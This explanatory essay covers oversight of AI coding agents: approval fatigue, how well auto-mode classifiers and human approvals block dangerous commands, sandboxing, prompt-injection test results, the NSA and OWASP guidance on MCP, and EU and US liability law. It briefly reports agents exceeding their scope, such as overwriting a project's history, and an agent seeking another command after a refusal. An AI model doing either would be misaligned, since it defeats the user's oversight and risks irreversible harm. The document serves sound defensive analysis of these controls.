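Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They recommend that approval prompts show whether an action is reversible, and that developers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach. If a user refuses one command for deleting a folder, the agent shouldn't look for another command that does the same thing.

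Fatigue may also affect people who review finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 percent from the earliest tenth of the reviews to the latest tenth. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But better code could also explain this pattern, since it gives reviewers less to comment on.

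### What automatic checks and sandboxes change

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only six of the 116 that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, about half a percentage point more.

Auto mode did less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent (about nine) of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be from 9 to 30 percent. Auto mode often identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user, for example by treating "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. It also blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions, or 0.4 percent.

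*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, which used 128 prompts that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. According to Yan's summary, the study found that automatic systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had little left to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automatic review can help. OpenAI's version reduced the success rate of attacks on that model from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and is still concerned about malicious packages that contain instructions for the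 agent.

A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts by letting the agent act freely where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. This helps only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and an agent that needs the internet or the user's mail has to leave it.

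In Yan's study, people who approved every action spent an average of eight seconds on each. The delay is longer when the user is away and the agent has to wait. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a person reviewed an agent's code rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the reviewers had more work waiting. Anthropic says teams using auto mode propose about 25 percent more code changes, although the teams that chose it may already have been more productive.

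Sixteen careful decisions are probably worth more than 100 careless ones. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The NSA's guidance and the OWASP list

Companies that connect agents to their own systems can also follow official advice. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) argues that people adopted MCP faster than its developers could make it secure. In one of its examples, a user could give GitHub's MCP server access to every public and private repository when the task might need only one. It also warns about rug pulls, in which a tool changes after the user has approved it.

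The NSA makes nine recommendations. It advises companies to use maintained servers, keep tools for public data separate from tools for sensitive data, check every argument passed to a tool, and run tools in sandboxes with minimal access. It also advises them to sign messages, inspect each tool's output before passing it on, keep detailed logs, fix known flaws, and scan their networks for unapproved MCP servers.

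The NSA's guidance is not legally binding. It predates the July 2026 version of MCP, which removed the sessions that the NSA worried attackers could hijack, but the NSA's criticism that authorization is optional still applies.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of security risks, has a similar list for MCP:

1. Exposed passwords and tokens
2. Permissions that grow over time
3. Tool poisoning
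4. Compromised software packages
5. Untrusted input that ends up in a command
6. Prompt injection
7. Weak checks on identity and access
8. Missing logs
9. MCP servers that the company doesn't know about
10. Information that leaks from one task or user to another

The list is still in beta. It covers most of what went wrong in the earlier cases, including postmark-mcp (entry 4) and the open server with 5,000 customer records (entry 7). It has no separate entry for approval fatigue.

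Dhamsania says the NSA observed that only two of the ten risks are in text that an agent reads, but he links to an article by a security vendor. The count is also debatable, since tool poisoning, prompt injection and leaks between tasks can all involve such text. He is right that most of the list concerns ordinary computer security.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has no separate rules for agents. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Companies will have to keep logs and make sure people can override or stop these systems. They must also help those people guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much, which is close to what Anthropic and Yan observed.

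The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An assistant that arranges coffee and pays bills would not normally be high-risk anyway. Some other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2026, companies whose AI systems deal directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

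EU payment law comes closer to requiring the verified human that Schneier and Sanders describe. Since 2019, banks have generally had to confirm a customer's identity in two ways before an online payment, and to tie the confirmation to the amount and the payee. They may skip this for payments of up to €30, but only until those payments total €100 or the customer has made five of them. The bank enforces these limits, so an assistant can't get around them by writing better code.

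The United States has no comparable federal law on agents. NIST, the government's standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, though a contract or a later law can make them compulsory. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report certain critical incidents, but it has no rule on when an agent needs human approval.

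### Who is liable

An agent isn't a legal person, so anyone it harms has to claim against a person or company. That could be the user, the company running the agent, the developer of the model or the author of a tool. Who has to pay depends on the contracts between them, who was careless, and the country's laws.

Courts and legislators have been unwilling to let companies shift blame to their AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that somebody else was at fault.

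In 2023, Schneier and Sanders warned against letting people shift their responsibilities to "artificial third parties", and the law has since moved toward their view on this point.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If an AI assistant permanently deleted somebody's family photographs because of a defect, the manufacturer could be liable. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, so Hugging Face would have to rely on other law.

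Who bears the loss from an unwanted payment depends mainly on whether the user authorised it. EU banks must generally refund unauthorised payments unless the customer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. If a prompt injection causes the assistant to request a payment and the user confirms it without reading, the bank has good grounds to treat it as authorised. The outcome is less clear if the user gave the assistant general permission to pay. US law allows software to make a contract on someone's behalf as long as its action is legally attributable to that person, which leaves the same question open. An approval prompt can therefore shift the cost of a mistake to the user even when it does little to prevent the mistake.

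### Binding rules or voluntary controls

The best argument for binding rules is that the people at risk often have no say in the controls. Hugging Face couldn't choose OpenAI's sandbox or decide when OpenAI's tests should restart. Customers can leave a company whose agents cause trouble, but outsiders have no business to withdraw. Companies also gain from faster agents, while others bear some of the harm from mistakes. Voluntary standards don't change this, and according to MCP's own documentation, the protocol can't enforce its security principles.

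The argument for leaving controls to developers and standards bodies is that they can change the controls quickly. MCP has revised its authorization rules four times since its launch. If a law passed in 2024 had required a person to approve every command, companies would still have to follow it, although human approval caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. National rules seemed futile to Schneier and Sanders in 2023, but they still wanted regulators to pursue them.

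This is a good argument against writing a specific kind of prompt or sandbox into law, but a much weaker one against liability, logging or incident reporting. A company that must pay for the damage its agents do to outsiders can still choose between better credentials, a stronger sandbox and more human review. Logs would let the victim show whose agent caused the damage, which took OpenAI and Hugging Face several days to work out in July.
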